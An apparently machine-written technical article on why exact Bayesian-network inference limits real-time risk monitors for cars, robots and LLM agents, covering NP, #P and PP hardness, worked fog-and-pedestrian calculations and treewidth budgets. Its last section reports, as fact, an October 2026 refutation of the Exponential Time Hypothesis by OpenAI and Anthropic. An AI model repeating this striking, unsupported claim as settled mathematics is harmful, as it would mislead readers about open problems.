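# How computational complexity limits exact probabilistic risk monitoring of autonomous systems in real time

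## What a runtime risk monitor has to compute

A runtime risk monitor is a program that runs alongside a vehicle, robot or software agent. It uses current observations to estimate the probability of harm, and raises an alarm or blocks an action when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Engineers use monitors because testing before deployment cannot cover every situation. For example, a camera may miss a pedestrian in fog, or a household robot may leave a stove burning. Many monitors make this estimate with a probabilistic model, which describes mathematically how weather, sensors, people and the machine depend on one another.

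In the worst case, the work needed to compute a probability from such a model grows exponentially with the number of variables. The monitor, however, has a fixed latency budget, the time within which its answer is still useful. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so it can be used to establish limits on what a monitor can compute within that budget.

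### The monitor as a loop

A runtime risk monitor repeatedly takes in the latest observations, uses a model to compute the probability of harm from them, and compares that probability with a threshold. If the probability is above the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm or blocks the next action. Otherwise, the system carries on.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, define a monitor as a function that maps a trace, the sequence of observations so far, to a number between 0 and 1. Their example is an autonomous aircraft approaching a runway on which ground vehicles are moving. A safety rule sets a minimum distance between the aircraft and the vehicles, and the risk is the probability of breaking that rule within a given number of further steps. Engineers usually multiply this probability by the severity of the outcome, and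 Skurka and colleagues note that their definition extends easily to that. The cameras give only noisy positions, and different situations on the runway can produce the same images, so even the best possible monitor will misjudge some situations.

The same loop works for software agents. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) considers a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It models the agent's behavior as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each step from one state to another, and estimates the probabilities from recorded runs. For instance, when the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, 31 of 184 recorded steps led to the stove being on, so that step gets a probability of 16.85%. At each decision, the monitor computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. In one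 case this probability is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the prompt of the language model that controls the agent. The agent can then turn off the stove before it leaves, though it can also ignore the warning. The same design also allows the monitor to halt the agent or call a human.

Some designs explicitly account for the severity of harm. *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023) proposes one for a drone, with three blocks. The first contains monitoring functions that check the sensors and the outputs of the neural networks. The second is a probabilistic model that uses these checks to compute the probability of each critical event, which the system then weights by the event's severity. The third accepts or discards navigation commands. The paper leaves implementation to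 future work.

An accurate risk estimate doesn't help if the alarm comes too late to brake. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that designers specify, for each condition they monitor, the signal, how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and the deadline for that response.

### A Bayesian network for fog and a pedestrian

A small example shows what the middle step of the loop involves. A car's monitor uses four variables, each with two values:

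- F: there is fog, with probability 0.1.
- P: there is a pedestrian ahead, with probability 0.05.
- V: a visibility sensor reads low, with probability 0.9 in fog and 0.1 otherwise.
- D: a pedestrian detector fires. With a pedestrian ahead it does so with probability 0.98 in clear air and 0.6 in fog. With no pedestrian it still fires with probability 0.01 in clear air and 0.05 in fog.

A joint distribution gives a probability to every complete combination of values. Four binary variables have 16 combinations, and every other probability in the model can be calculated from those 16 probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a direct table of *n* binary variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 independent numbers, which is over a billion for 30 variables.

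A Bayesian network stores the same information more compactly. It is a directed acyclic graph: each variable is a node, arrows run to it from the variables it directly depends on (its parents), and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of its parents. The probability of a complete combination is the product of one entry from each table. Writing Pr for probability, the fog network gives

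Pr(F, P, V, D) = Pr(F) × Pr(P) × Pr(V | F) × Pr(D | P, F).

The bar means "given". The distribution now takes eight numbers to specify instead of 15 because the graph leaves out some dependencies. Fog and pedestrians occur independently here, and the visibility sensor responds only to fog.

The numbers are invented, but real detectors also do worse in fog. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on a large set of driving images. It found about 65% of the people in clear daytime scenes, but 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two people are too few to give a precise rate, though the drop is large.

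### Three kinds of query

The observed values are the evidence. A query is a question answered using the model, and inference is the computation that produces the answer. The answer is exact if it equals the true value under the model, and approximate if the method allows some error. *BayesL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2025) describes a language for querying Bayesian networks, and three of its basic query types matter here.

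A marginal query computes the probability of a variable before any evidence is observed. For example, the probability that the visibility sensor reads low is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A risk monitor normally needs a conditional query, which computes a probability given evidence, such as the probability that a pedestrian is present given that the detector is silent.

The answer depends on the visibility sensor. For each reading, four combinations of fog and pedestrian are possible, and the network gives the probability of each one together with the evidence:

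| Pedestrian | Fog | Detector silent, visibility low | Detector silent, visibility high |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.0018 | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0002 |
| yes | no | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00009 | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.00081 |
| no | yes | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.081225 | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.009025 |
| no | no | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.084645 | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.761805 |
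| Total | | 0.16776 | 0.77184 |

The conditional probability of a pedestrian is the sum of the two rows with a pedestrian divided by the column total. This is 0.00189 / 0.16776, or about 1.13%, with low visibility and 0.00101 / 0.77184, or about 0.13%, with high visibility. The detector reports nothing in either case, but a missing detection is weaker evidence of an empty road when visibility is low. With a threshold of 1%, the car slows down in the first case and carries on in the second. Underestimating the first probability by 0.13 percentage points would be enough to suppress the alarm.

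The example also shows the tradeoff in setting an alarm threshold. A silent detector and low visibility occur together about 17% of the time, and in nearly 99% of those moments there is no pedestrian, so the alarm is false. But the alarm also covers about 65% of the cases in which the detector misses someone. A threshold of 2% would eliminate both the false alarms and this protection. Skurka and colleagues describe this as a balance between too many alarms and unnoticed dangers. The designer has to choose that balance, since more computing power can't determine it.

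The third type, the most probable explanation, finds the most likely combination of values for all the unobserved variables. The largest entry in both columns is the one with no fog and no pedestrian, so this query returns the same answer whatever the visibility sensor reads. It is useful for diagnosis but a poor guide to risk, because harm is usually one of the less likely possibilities.

A monitor makes a decision by checking whether a conditional probability exceeds a threshold, for example whether Pr(P | evidence) is greater than 0.01. Nicoletti and colleagues include both plain probabilities and threshold questions of this form in their language.

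Queries are rich when any subset of the variables may be observed and any other variable asked about. If the visibility sensor breaks, the monitor must compute the risk from the detector's silence alone, which gives 0.0029 / 0.9396, or about 0.31%. After an accident, an investigator might ask how likely fog was, given that a pedestrian was there and the detector stayed silent. That probability is 0.002 / 0.0029, or about 69%. One network can answer all of these queries, but storing the answers in advance quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Each variable can be observed with one value, observed with the other, or unobserved, so four variables allow 3⁴ = 81 patterns of evidence and thirty allow about 200 trillion. The task is much easier for a monitor with one fixed query and a few sensors that never fail.

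### A network for automated valet parking

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) builds a larger model of this kind for automated valet parking. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off area, and the car drives itself to a free space. The car relies on a neural network to detect obstacles and must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

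The design begins with a fault tree, a diagram in which safety engineers trace an accident back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce an event, and an OR gate joins causes that can each produce it alone. Each event in the tree becomes a variable in the Bayesian network, and each gate becomes a probability table. If two independent causes have probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, an AND gate gives 0.02 and an OR gate gives 0.28. Experts fill in the initial tables, and simulation data can refine them.

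The design also accounts for the uncertainty of the detector itself. Monte Carlo Dropout runs the detector's neural network several times on the same input, switching off a different random set of units each time. The more the outputs vary, the less reliable the detection is. The design adds this measure to its network of variables and links it to the variables for how completely the training data cover the relevant scenarios and how well current conditions match those the car was designed for.

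While the car drives, the program takes in measurements of weather, lighting, road and speed as evidence, sorted into bands. Fog has five bands, the thickest for visibility below 60 metres, and speed has three. Fog, speed, rain, snow and two kinds of lighting alone give 1,350 combinations of conditions. The program then computes a conditional probability by the same division as in the fog example. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the design in the driving simulator CARLA, changing the weather as the car drove.

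The result is a confidence score for the detector, and turning it into a collision probability would take a further step. The demonstration has no alarm threshold and no reported computation times, so it does not show that the network could meet a deadline in a real car.

Large networks present other obstacles besides speed. Herd and colleagues consider a Bayesian network of a whole driving system particularly hard to build and maintain. They model each component separately and have not yet tested how the models would combine.

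### How the cost grows

The table for the fog example used enumeration, the simplest method of exact inference, which lists every combination consistent with the evidence, computes the probability of each, and adds the probabilities. Two variables were unobserved, so there were four products for each visibility reading. Adding an unobserved wet road to the model would make eight, and every further binary variable would double the number again. Herd and colleagues' driving conditions multiply in the same way. Rain and wind, with two values each, make four situations, and adding day and night makes eight.

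A computer that evaluates a billion combinations per second needs about one second for 30 unobserved variables, 18 minutes for 40, and more than 36 years for 60. A machine ten times faster could handle only three more variables in the same time. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* describes methods that can be much more efficient when the network is not highly interconnected. The amount of computation they require depends on treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree.

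Complexity theorists study how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of its input, so that their results don't depend on a particular machine. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that number stays below some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For *n* = 60, *n*³ is 216,000, while 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion. Polynomial time is a rough standard of feasibility, because a polynomial-time program may not finish in 50 milliseconds and an exponential-time one can be quick on a small model.

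The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long finding one takes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares such problems to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long search to complete but can be checked at a glance. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula, such as "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*)", can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking one assignment is easy, but *n* variables have 2ⁿ assignments.

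A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. Such a problem is at least as hard as satisfiability and thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. NP-hardness does not prove that no such method exists. The conjecture that P and NP differ is still open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* says it is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, discusses whether a proof is near, a question prompted by the recent run of proofs found with AI. NP-hardness also describes the worst case, and many instances of an NP-hard problem are easy.

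The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to find how many solutions exist rather than whether one exists. The formula above is true for four of its eight assignments. Finding any one of the four shows that the formula is satisfiable, but the count must include them all. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a solution exists exactly when the count is not zero.

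Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, draw the same distinction between the queries of a Bayesian network. Finding the most probable explanation is hard because there are exponentially many complete combinations to search, although the probability of any one is easy to compute. Computing the probability of an event means adding up the weights of all the combinations in which it occurs. Both numbers that the monitor divides in the fog example are weighted counts of this kind. The first, 0.00189, adds up two combinations, and the second, 0.16776, adds up four.

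## Why exact inference is hard in general

Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction, which translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another. It turns a logical formula into a network in which one node has a positive probability of being true exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. A fast general algorithm for exact inference could therefore be used to solve satisfiability quickly.

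### Translating a formula into a network

Consider the formula "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*)". Each bracketed part is a clause, and an assignment satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. A University of Illinois course page describes the translation, which takes three steps:

1. For each logical variable, add a node without parents that is true with probability 1/2. Here these are three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*.
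2. For each clause, add a node whose parents are the variables in that clause. Its table contains only zeros and ones, so that the node is true exactly when the clause is. Call these nodes K1, K2 and K3.
3. Join the clause nodes with a chain of "and" nodes. D1 is true when K1 and K2 are both true, and D2 is true when D1 and K3 are both true.

D2 is then true exactly when the whole formula is. The coins can fall in eight ways:

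| *a* | *b* | *c* | K1 | K2 | K3 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has probability 1/8 and two rows make D2 true, so Pr(D2) = 1/4. With *n* variables, each satisfying assignment adds 1/2ⁿ to the probability that the last node is true. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, that probability is 0.

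The reduction needs the chain of "and" nodes because it would prove nothing if the network were exponentially larger than the formula. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the size of the problem is the total size of the probability tables. A single "and" node with 200 clauses as parents would need a table with 2²⁰⁰ rows, while a chain of 199 "and" nodes with two parents each needs 796 rows in all.

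The same idea works for variables with more than two values. *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009) gives an example with four three-valued variables and five constraints on pairs of them. Three of the 81 combinations meet every constraint, so the final "and" node is true with probability 3/81.

### Computing the probability means counting

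Pr(D2) also gives the number of satisfying assignments, since multiplying it by 8 gives 2. In general, that number is 2ⁿ times the probability of the last node, so a program for exact inference can also solve the counting problems in #P. Littman (1999), in *Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability*, credits Roth (1996) with proving that inference is #P-complete, which means that it belongs to #P and is at least as hard as every other problem there. Kwisthout and de Campos point out in *Lecture notes* that inference belongs to #P only up to division by a known number, because a probability is a fraction and not a count.

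Counting a formula's solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) proves this for monotone formulas, which contain no "not". Setting every variable to true satisfies such a formula, but counting all its solutions is intractable, even with very short clauses.

This matters for safety models because a fault tree made of AND and OR gates is a monotone formula. The accident clearly happens if every cause occurs. If the causes are independent and each feeds only one gate, an engineer can also compute the accident's probability by working up the tree one gate at a time. Shared causes make the calculation hard. If one power failure can disable both the camera and the brakes, the two branches are not independent, and multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer.

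### Asking whether the risk exceeds a threshold

Deciding whether the risk exceeds the monitor's threshold is a problem in the complexity class PP (probabilistic polynomial time). A yes-or-no problem is in PP if some randomized polynomial-time program answers "yes" with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when "yes" is correct. The margin above 1/2 may be extremely small.

Kwisthout and de Campos prove that the threshold question is in PP by constructing such a program. For the fog network, with a silent detector, low visibility and a threshold of 1%, the program could draw a random value for each variable from the tables, parents first. If the draw contradicts the evidence, it would answer "yes" with probability 0.5. If the draw matches, it would answer "yes" with probability 0.995 when there is a pedestrian and 0.495 when there is none. These last two probabilities average exactly 0.5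 when the conditional risk is 1%. The true risk is 1.13%, so the program would answer "yes" with an overall probability of 0.5001.

It would take tens of millions of runs of this program to distinguish a probability of 0.5001 from 0.5, although computing the exact answer takes only a few multiplications. In larger networks, the margin can shrink exponentially with the number of variables. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, observes that the number of runs then also grows exponentially, so one might as well use brute force.

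The standard PP-complete problem, MAJSAT, is to decide whether a majority of assignments satisfy a formula. This is equivalent to deciding whether the last node in the network built from the formula has a probability above 1/2. The monitor's threshold question is therefore at least as hard as MAJSAT. Littman, Majercik and Pitassi also found a translation from networks to formulas, which makes the threshold question PP-complete.

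PP contains all of NP, and a small change to Cooper's network shows why. If we add an independent coin that is true with probability 0.01, the probability that the coin or the formula is true is 0.01 plus 0.99 times the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. This exceeds 0.01 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Kwisthout uses the same argument with a fair coin and a threshold of one half. With 50 variables, the excess over the threshold may be less than one part in a quadrillion, too small to matter in engineering practice. But tolerating small errors does not remove the difficulty in general, because there are hardness results for approximation too.

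Deciding whether a probability is at least a given threshold is not much easier than computing the probability. Littman points out that binary search recovers the probability from a series of these yes-or-no questions. In the three-coin example, Pr(D2) must be a multiple of 1/8. Asking in turn whether it is at least 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 gives the answers no, yes and no, so it must be 1/4.

A monitor usually has one fixed threshold, but changing the network can have the same effect as changing the threshold. For example, if a fair coin chooses between the event of interest and an unrelated event that has probability 3/4, the chosen event occurs with probability at least 1/2 exactly when the event of interest has probability at least 1/4.

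Formulas with short clauses are an exception. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, fix a maximum clause length and a fraction, such as 1/2 or 1/100. They prove that a program can decide in linear time whether at least that fraction of assignments satisfies the formula. Many researchers had believed otherwise, and Kwisthout's 2011 survey lists the version with three-variable clauses and a majority threshold as PP-complete.

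The method works because clauses that share no variables are independent. A clause with three variables is true for at most 7/8 of assignments, so the probability that 35 such clauses are all true is below 1% if they share no variables, and the program can answer "no" without counting satisfying assignments. If a formula has only a few clauses that share no variables, then every clause contains at least one variable from a small set, and the program can use that structure instead.

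The exception depends on limiting the length of every clause. Akmal and Williams show that adding a single clause of unlimited length to a formula with three-variable clauses makes the majority question NP-hard. A Bayesian network can represent a long clause as a chain of small "or" nodes, so the monitor's question remains PP-complete for networks in general. The exception still shows that answering a threshold question sometimes requires much less information than the exact probability. For example, a program that establishes that the risk is at most 0.9% has answered the question for a threshold of 1%.

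### What the theorems cover

*A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* states that Cooper's theorem covers networks of any type, with any subset of nodes as evidence, and concerns worst-case running time. So if P differs from NP, no program can give exact answers for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

The theorems about inference depend on the conjecture that P and NP differ, which was still unproved in early December 2026, though few complexity theorists expect it to be false. Even a fast algorithm for satisfiability might not make exact inference fast, because no one knows how to turn a fast algorithm for finding solutions into a fast one for counting them. Huggins describes #P as a class that researchers believe to be much harder than NP.

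"Takes exponential time" is a stronger claim than "NP-hard", though people often treat them as the same. If P differs from NP, exact inference has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it could still have one whose running time grows faster than any polynomial and slower than an exponential. Kwisthout and Bodlaender note that ruling out such algorithms for satisfiability requires a further assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the number of steps needed to solve satisfiability with three-variable clauses grows exponentially with the number of variables.

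### From "NP-hard" to "impossible in practice"

A deployed monitor often uses a single network that engineers fixed before deployment, so only the evidence changes. Cooper's theorem concerns all networks as they grow, so it does not imply that a particular monitor is slow. An early paper, *Algorithms for Bayesian belief network precomputation*, cites Cooper's result and considers doing some of the work before any query arrives.

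Cozman and Mauá (2016), in *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages*, treat inference with a fixed network as a separate problem and call its difficulty query complexity. They credit Darwiche and Provan with showing that any fixed network can be compiled into a structure that answers threshold questions in linear time. The problem is therefore easy, in complexity terms, for every fixed network.

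That result is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts the size of the compiled structure as a constant for a fixed network, even though that size can be exponential in the number of variables. By that standard, even a table of stored answers to every possible query has constant size. An engineer cannot use either theorem to determine whether queries on a particular network will finish within 50 milliseconds, and has to compile the network and time them instead.

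Some monitors may build a new network for each traffic scene instead of using a fixed one. The network could come from a template with one variable for each road user and one for each pair that might collide. Ten road users would give 55 variables and twenty would give 210. Because the network grows with the traffic, the hardness results become relevant again unless the designer limits the size or structure of the scene. Cozman and Mauá study templates of this kind, using students and their friendships as the example. They find that the complexity of inference ranges from polynomial to exponential, depending on the logical language used to write the template.

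Worst-case results are also a poor guide to typical running times. Modern satisfiability solvers often solve structured formulas with more than a million variables. Littman tested one algorithm on 1,000 random formulas with 20 variables, varying the number of clauses. Formulas with few clauses were easy, those with many were fairly easy, and those in between were the hardest.

Littman also compared four problems from different complexity classes. MAJSAT took the most work at its peak, although two of the others belong to classes that contain PP, MAJSAT's own class, and should be at least as hard. Littman thinks this is probably because the algorithm can stop early when it only has to find one good value for a variable, but usually has to examine both values when it must average over them. The formulas were small and random, so we can't use the results to predict the speed of a real monitor.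 But they suggest that the success of satisfiability solvers may not carry over fully to exact inference, which requires averaging.

The difficulty can also depend on which values the monitor observes. Suppose each warning light in a car comes on if at least one of several independent faults has occurred. The probability that a given set of lights is off is easy to compute, because it is the product of the probabilities that each relevant fault is absent. It is much harder to compute the probability that a given set of lights is on, because different combinations of shared faults can explain it. Cozman and Mauá prove that, for networks built only from independent causes and OR nodes, the threshold question takes polynomial time if the query and evidence contain only false values, but is PP-complete without that restriction.

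The threshold question is still PP-complete under many other simplifications. *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, by Kwisthout and de Campos, lists several: having no evidence, limiting the number of values per variable, and allowing only true values as evidence. But the question can be answered in polynomial time on trees, and on graphs whose treewidth stays below a fixed limit.

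## Treewidth and the cost of exact inference

Enumeration takes exponential time because it combines all the unobserved variables at once. Better algorithms combine fewer variables at a time, and the network's treewidth determines how few they can combine. A network with thousands of variables can be quick to query if its treewidth is small, while exact queries can be impractical on a network of fifty densely connected variables. In *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022) credit Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter with revealing this role of treewidth in 1988.

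### Moral graphs and tree decompositions

For inference, the relevant treewidth is that of the moral graph. The moral graph of a Bayesian network has the same links as the network, without their directions, plus a link between any two variables that share a child. In the fog network, fog (F) and pedestrian (P) are both parents of the detector (D), so the moral graph adds the link F–P to the links F–V, F–D and P–D. The extra link reflects the detector's table, which has an entry for every combination of F, P and D, so any calculation with that table has to handle all three variables together.

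A tree decomposition sorts the variables of a graph into overlapping groups, called bags, and joins the bags into a tree. It must meet three conditions:

- Every variable is in at least one bag.
- Any two linked variables are together in at least one bag.
- If a variable is in two bags, it is also in every bag on the path between them.

The fog network has a decomposition with two bags, {V, F} and {F, P, D}. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, which is 2 here. The treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. Subtracting one gives trees a treewidth of 1. The fog network has a treewidth of 2 because F, P and D are all linked to one another, so every decomposition must have a bag that contains all three.

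### Variable elimination on the fog network

Variable elimination removes the unobserved variables one at a time. To remove a variable, the program multiplies all the tables that include it and sums the product over that variable's values. This produces a new table without that variable.

Suppose again that the detector is silent and visibility is low. Removing fog leaves one number for each value of P:

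- Pedestrian: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0378
- No pedestrian: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.1746

The program then multiplies these by the probabilities of a pedestrian and of no pedestrian, which gives 0.05 × 0.0378 = 0.00189 and 0.95 × 0.1746 = 0.16587. Dividing 0.00189 by their sum, 0.16776, gives about 1.13%, the same answer as before.

The saving is negligible in such a small network, but it grows quickly. In a chain of 100 binary variables, each depending only on the one before, enumeration must consider 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Variable elimination works along the chain two variables at a time, with four table entries per step, or about 400 in all.

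The order in which the monitor removes variables affects how large its tables get. If it has no observations yet and removes fog first, it builds a table over all four variables, with 16 entries. If it removes the visibility sensor first, the largest table covers F, P and D and has 8 entries. Each elimination order corresponds to a tree decomposition, and the tables correspond to its bags. With the best order, the largest table covers *w* + 1 variables, where *w* is the treewidth.

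Observations shrink the tables, since an observed variable has only one possible value. Once both sensors are read, the largest table in the fog example covers only F and P. These two variables remain linked because, although fog and pedestrians occur independently, fog could explain why a silent detector missed a pedestrian.

A junction tree is a tree decomposition with a table stored for each bag. A program sends summaries from the outer bags to a central one, and then back out. These two passes compute the probability of every variable given the evidence, with roughly twice the work of a single query. This suits a monitor that tracks several hazards at once.

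### How much treewidth a deadline allows

Suppose a network has *n* variables with *d* values each, and treewidth *w*. Each removal builds a table over at most *w* + 1 variables, which has at most *d*^(*w*+1) entries. With *n* removals, the total cost is about

*n* × *d*^(*w*+1)

table operations. The cost is proportional to the number of variables but exponential in the treewidth.

The following table applies the formula to a junction tree with 100 bags, all of the maximum size, on a processor that performs a billion table operations per second. The last column assumes eight bytes per number.

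| Treewidth | Time, two values per variable | Time, five values per variable | Memory for one table, two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.03 ms | 39 ms | 2 kB |
| 10 | 0.2 ms | 4.9 s | 16 kB |
| 17 | 26 ms | 4.4 days | 2 MB |
| 20 | 0.2 s | 1.5 years | 17 MB |
| 30 | 215 s | 15 million years | 17 GB |

A latency budget of 50 ms therefore allows a treewidth of 17 with binary variables and 7 with five-valued ones. With binary variables, width 18 would take 52 ms and each further unit doubles the time, so a processor ten times faster would allow only about three more units (log₂ 10 is 3.3). With five-valued variables, it would allow one or two more. The number of values is partly the designer's choice. The valet-parking network sorts fog into five bands, and using two instead would allow more connections between variables within the same budget.

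These figures are rough. In most networks only a few bags reach the maximum size, which shortens the actual running time, but tables too large for the processor's fast memory lengthen it. Parallel hardware also shortens it, but the work still doubles with each added unit of width.

### What raises treewidth in a traffic scene

If each car in a single lane reacts only to the car in front, a model with one variable per car forms a chain. Its treewidth is 1, however many cars there are.

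At a junction without signals, every driver may react to every other. A set of *k* variables all linked to one another has treewidth *k* − 1 (*Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction*, 2022). If each of ten road users can choose among five manoeuvres, the largest table has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, entries, which take about 10 ms to process at the speed assumed above. With twenty road users, the table has 95 trillion entries and takes more than a day to process.

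Shared effects raise treewidth even if the road users ignore one another. If a camera's output depends on the positions of ten vehicles, all ten are parents of the same node, and the moral graph links every pair of them. A variable for each possible collision also links the two road users involved. The template from the previous section, with one variable per road user and one per pair, therefore has a treewidth of at least 9 for ten road users and 19 for twenty.

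Engineers commonly limit the number of parents of each variable, a rule of thumb mentioned in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010). This helps, but it doesn't guarantee a small treewidth. For example, a map might divide the road into 20 × 20 cells, each either free or occupied, where each cell depends only on its neighbours to the left and above. No cell has more than two parents, but the network has a treewidth of at least 20, because an ℓ × ℓ grid has treewidth ℓ (*Polynomial treewidth forces a large grid-like-minor*, 2008). By the cost formula, inference would take at least 0.8 seconds, compared with less than two microseconds if the same 400 cells were in a single line.

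Finding the best decomposition is itself NP-hard. Bonnet (2024), in *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound*, proved that even approximating treewidth within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard. In practice, programs use simple rules, such as always removing the variable with the fewest remaining neighbours. These rules give a valid decomposition but not always the best one, and three unnecessary units of width make inference on binary variables eight times slower. Engineers with a fixed network can search for hours before deployment, but a monitor that builds a new network for each scene has to find a good decomposition within its latency limit.

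### The necessity theorem

The cost formula describes variable elimination and junction trees, but Kwisthout and colleagues proved that no algorithm for arbitrary networks can avoid the exponential growth if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true. The ETH is the conjecture that satisfiability with *n* variables and three-variable clauses takes at least on the order of *c*ⁿ steps for some constant *c* > 1.

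Their proof starts from constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing a value for each variable so that every constraint on a pair of variables holds. One example is colouring a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The graph of such a problem links any two variables that appear in the same constraint. Dániel Marx proved in 2007 that, under the ETH, the treewidth of this graph limits how fast any algorithm can solve the problem. Kwisthout and colleagues extended this limit to Bayesian networks with a reduction that almost preserves treewidth.

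The reduction turns variables and constraints into nodes the same way the previous section's translation did with variables and clauses, but it joins the constraint nodes differently. It uses a tree of "and" nodes, one for each bag in a tree decomposition of the graph built so far. The parents of each "and" node are the constraint nodes in its bag and the "and" nodes of the bags directly below it.

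The "and" node at the top has a positive probability of being true exactly when the problem has a solution. The earlier translation joined its clauses in a chain, in any order. Such a chain, or a balanced binary tree of "and" nodes, can connect distant parts of a network and raise its treewidth considerably. Joining the "and" nodes along the tree decomposition instead adds at most three nodes to each bag (its own "and" node and those of up to two bags below it), so the treewidth rises by at most three.

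To state the theorem, let *G* be the moral graph, tw its treewidth, and |*B*| the number of bits needed to write down the network. Suppose an algorithm can decide, for arbitrary networks, whether a conditional probability is greater than zero, and does so in time

*f*(*G*) · |*B*|^o(tw / log tw)

for some computable function *f*. Then the ETH is false. The notation o(tw / log tw) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than tw / log tw. The exponent for junction trees is proportional to tw, so under the ETH an algorithm could improve on it by a logarithmic factor at most.

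The function *f* can grow arbitrarily fast, provided it depends only on the graph, so the theorem restricts only how running time grows with the number of values per variable. It doesn't restrict inference on binary networks, where the junction tree's running time of *n* × 2^(*w*+1) already depends only on the graph.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives their running time as 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) for counting the satisfying assignments of a formula with *n* variables and clauses of fixed length. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which contradicts the hypothesis. Theorems that rule out an algorithm only by showing that it would make the ETH false therefore no longer rule it out.

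The new algorithms do not make monitors faster. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated that for formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's method overtakes the best older ones only at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, even after several improvements. That is far more clauses than there are atoms in the observable universe. High treewidth also remains an obstacle for OpenAI's approach. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) proves that algorithms of this kind cannot run in polynomial time on formulas whose treewidth grows faster than the square of log *n*.

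Much of what the necessity theorem established also follows from assumptions that have not been refuted. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability with three-variable clauses in time 2^(*n*^(1−ε)). They also give a general rule for turning reductions into lower bounds.

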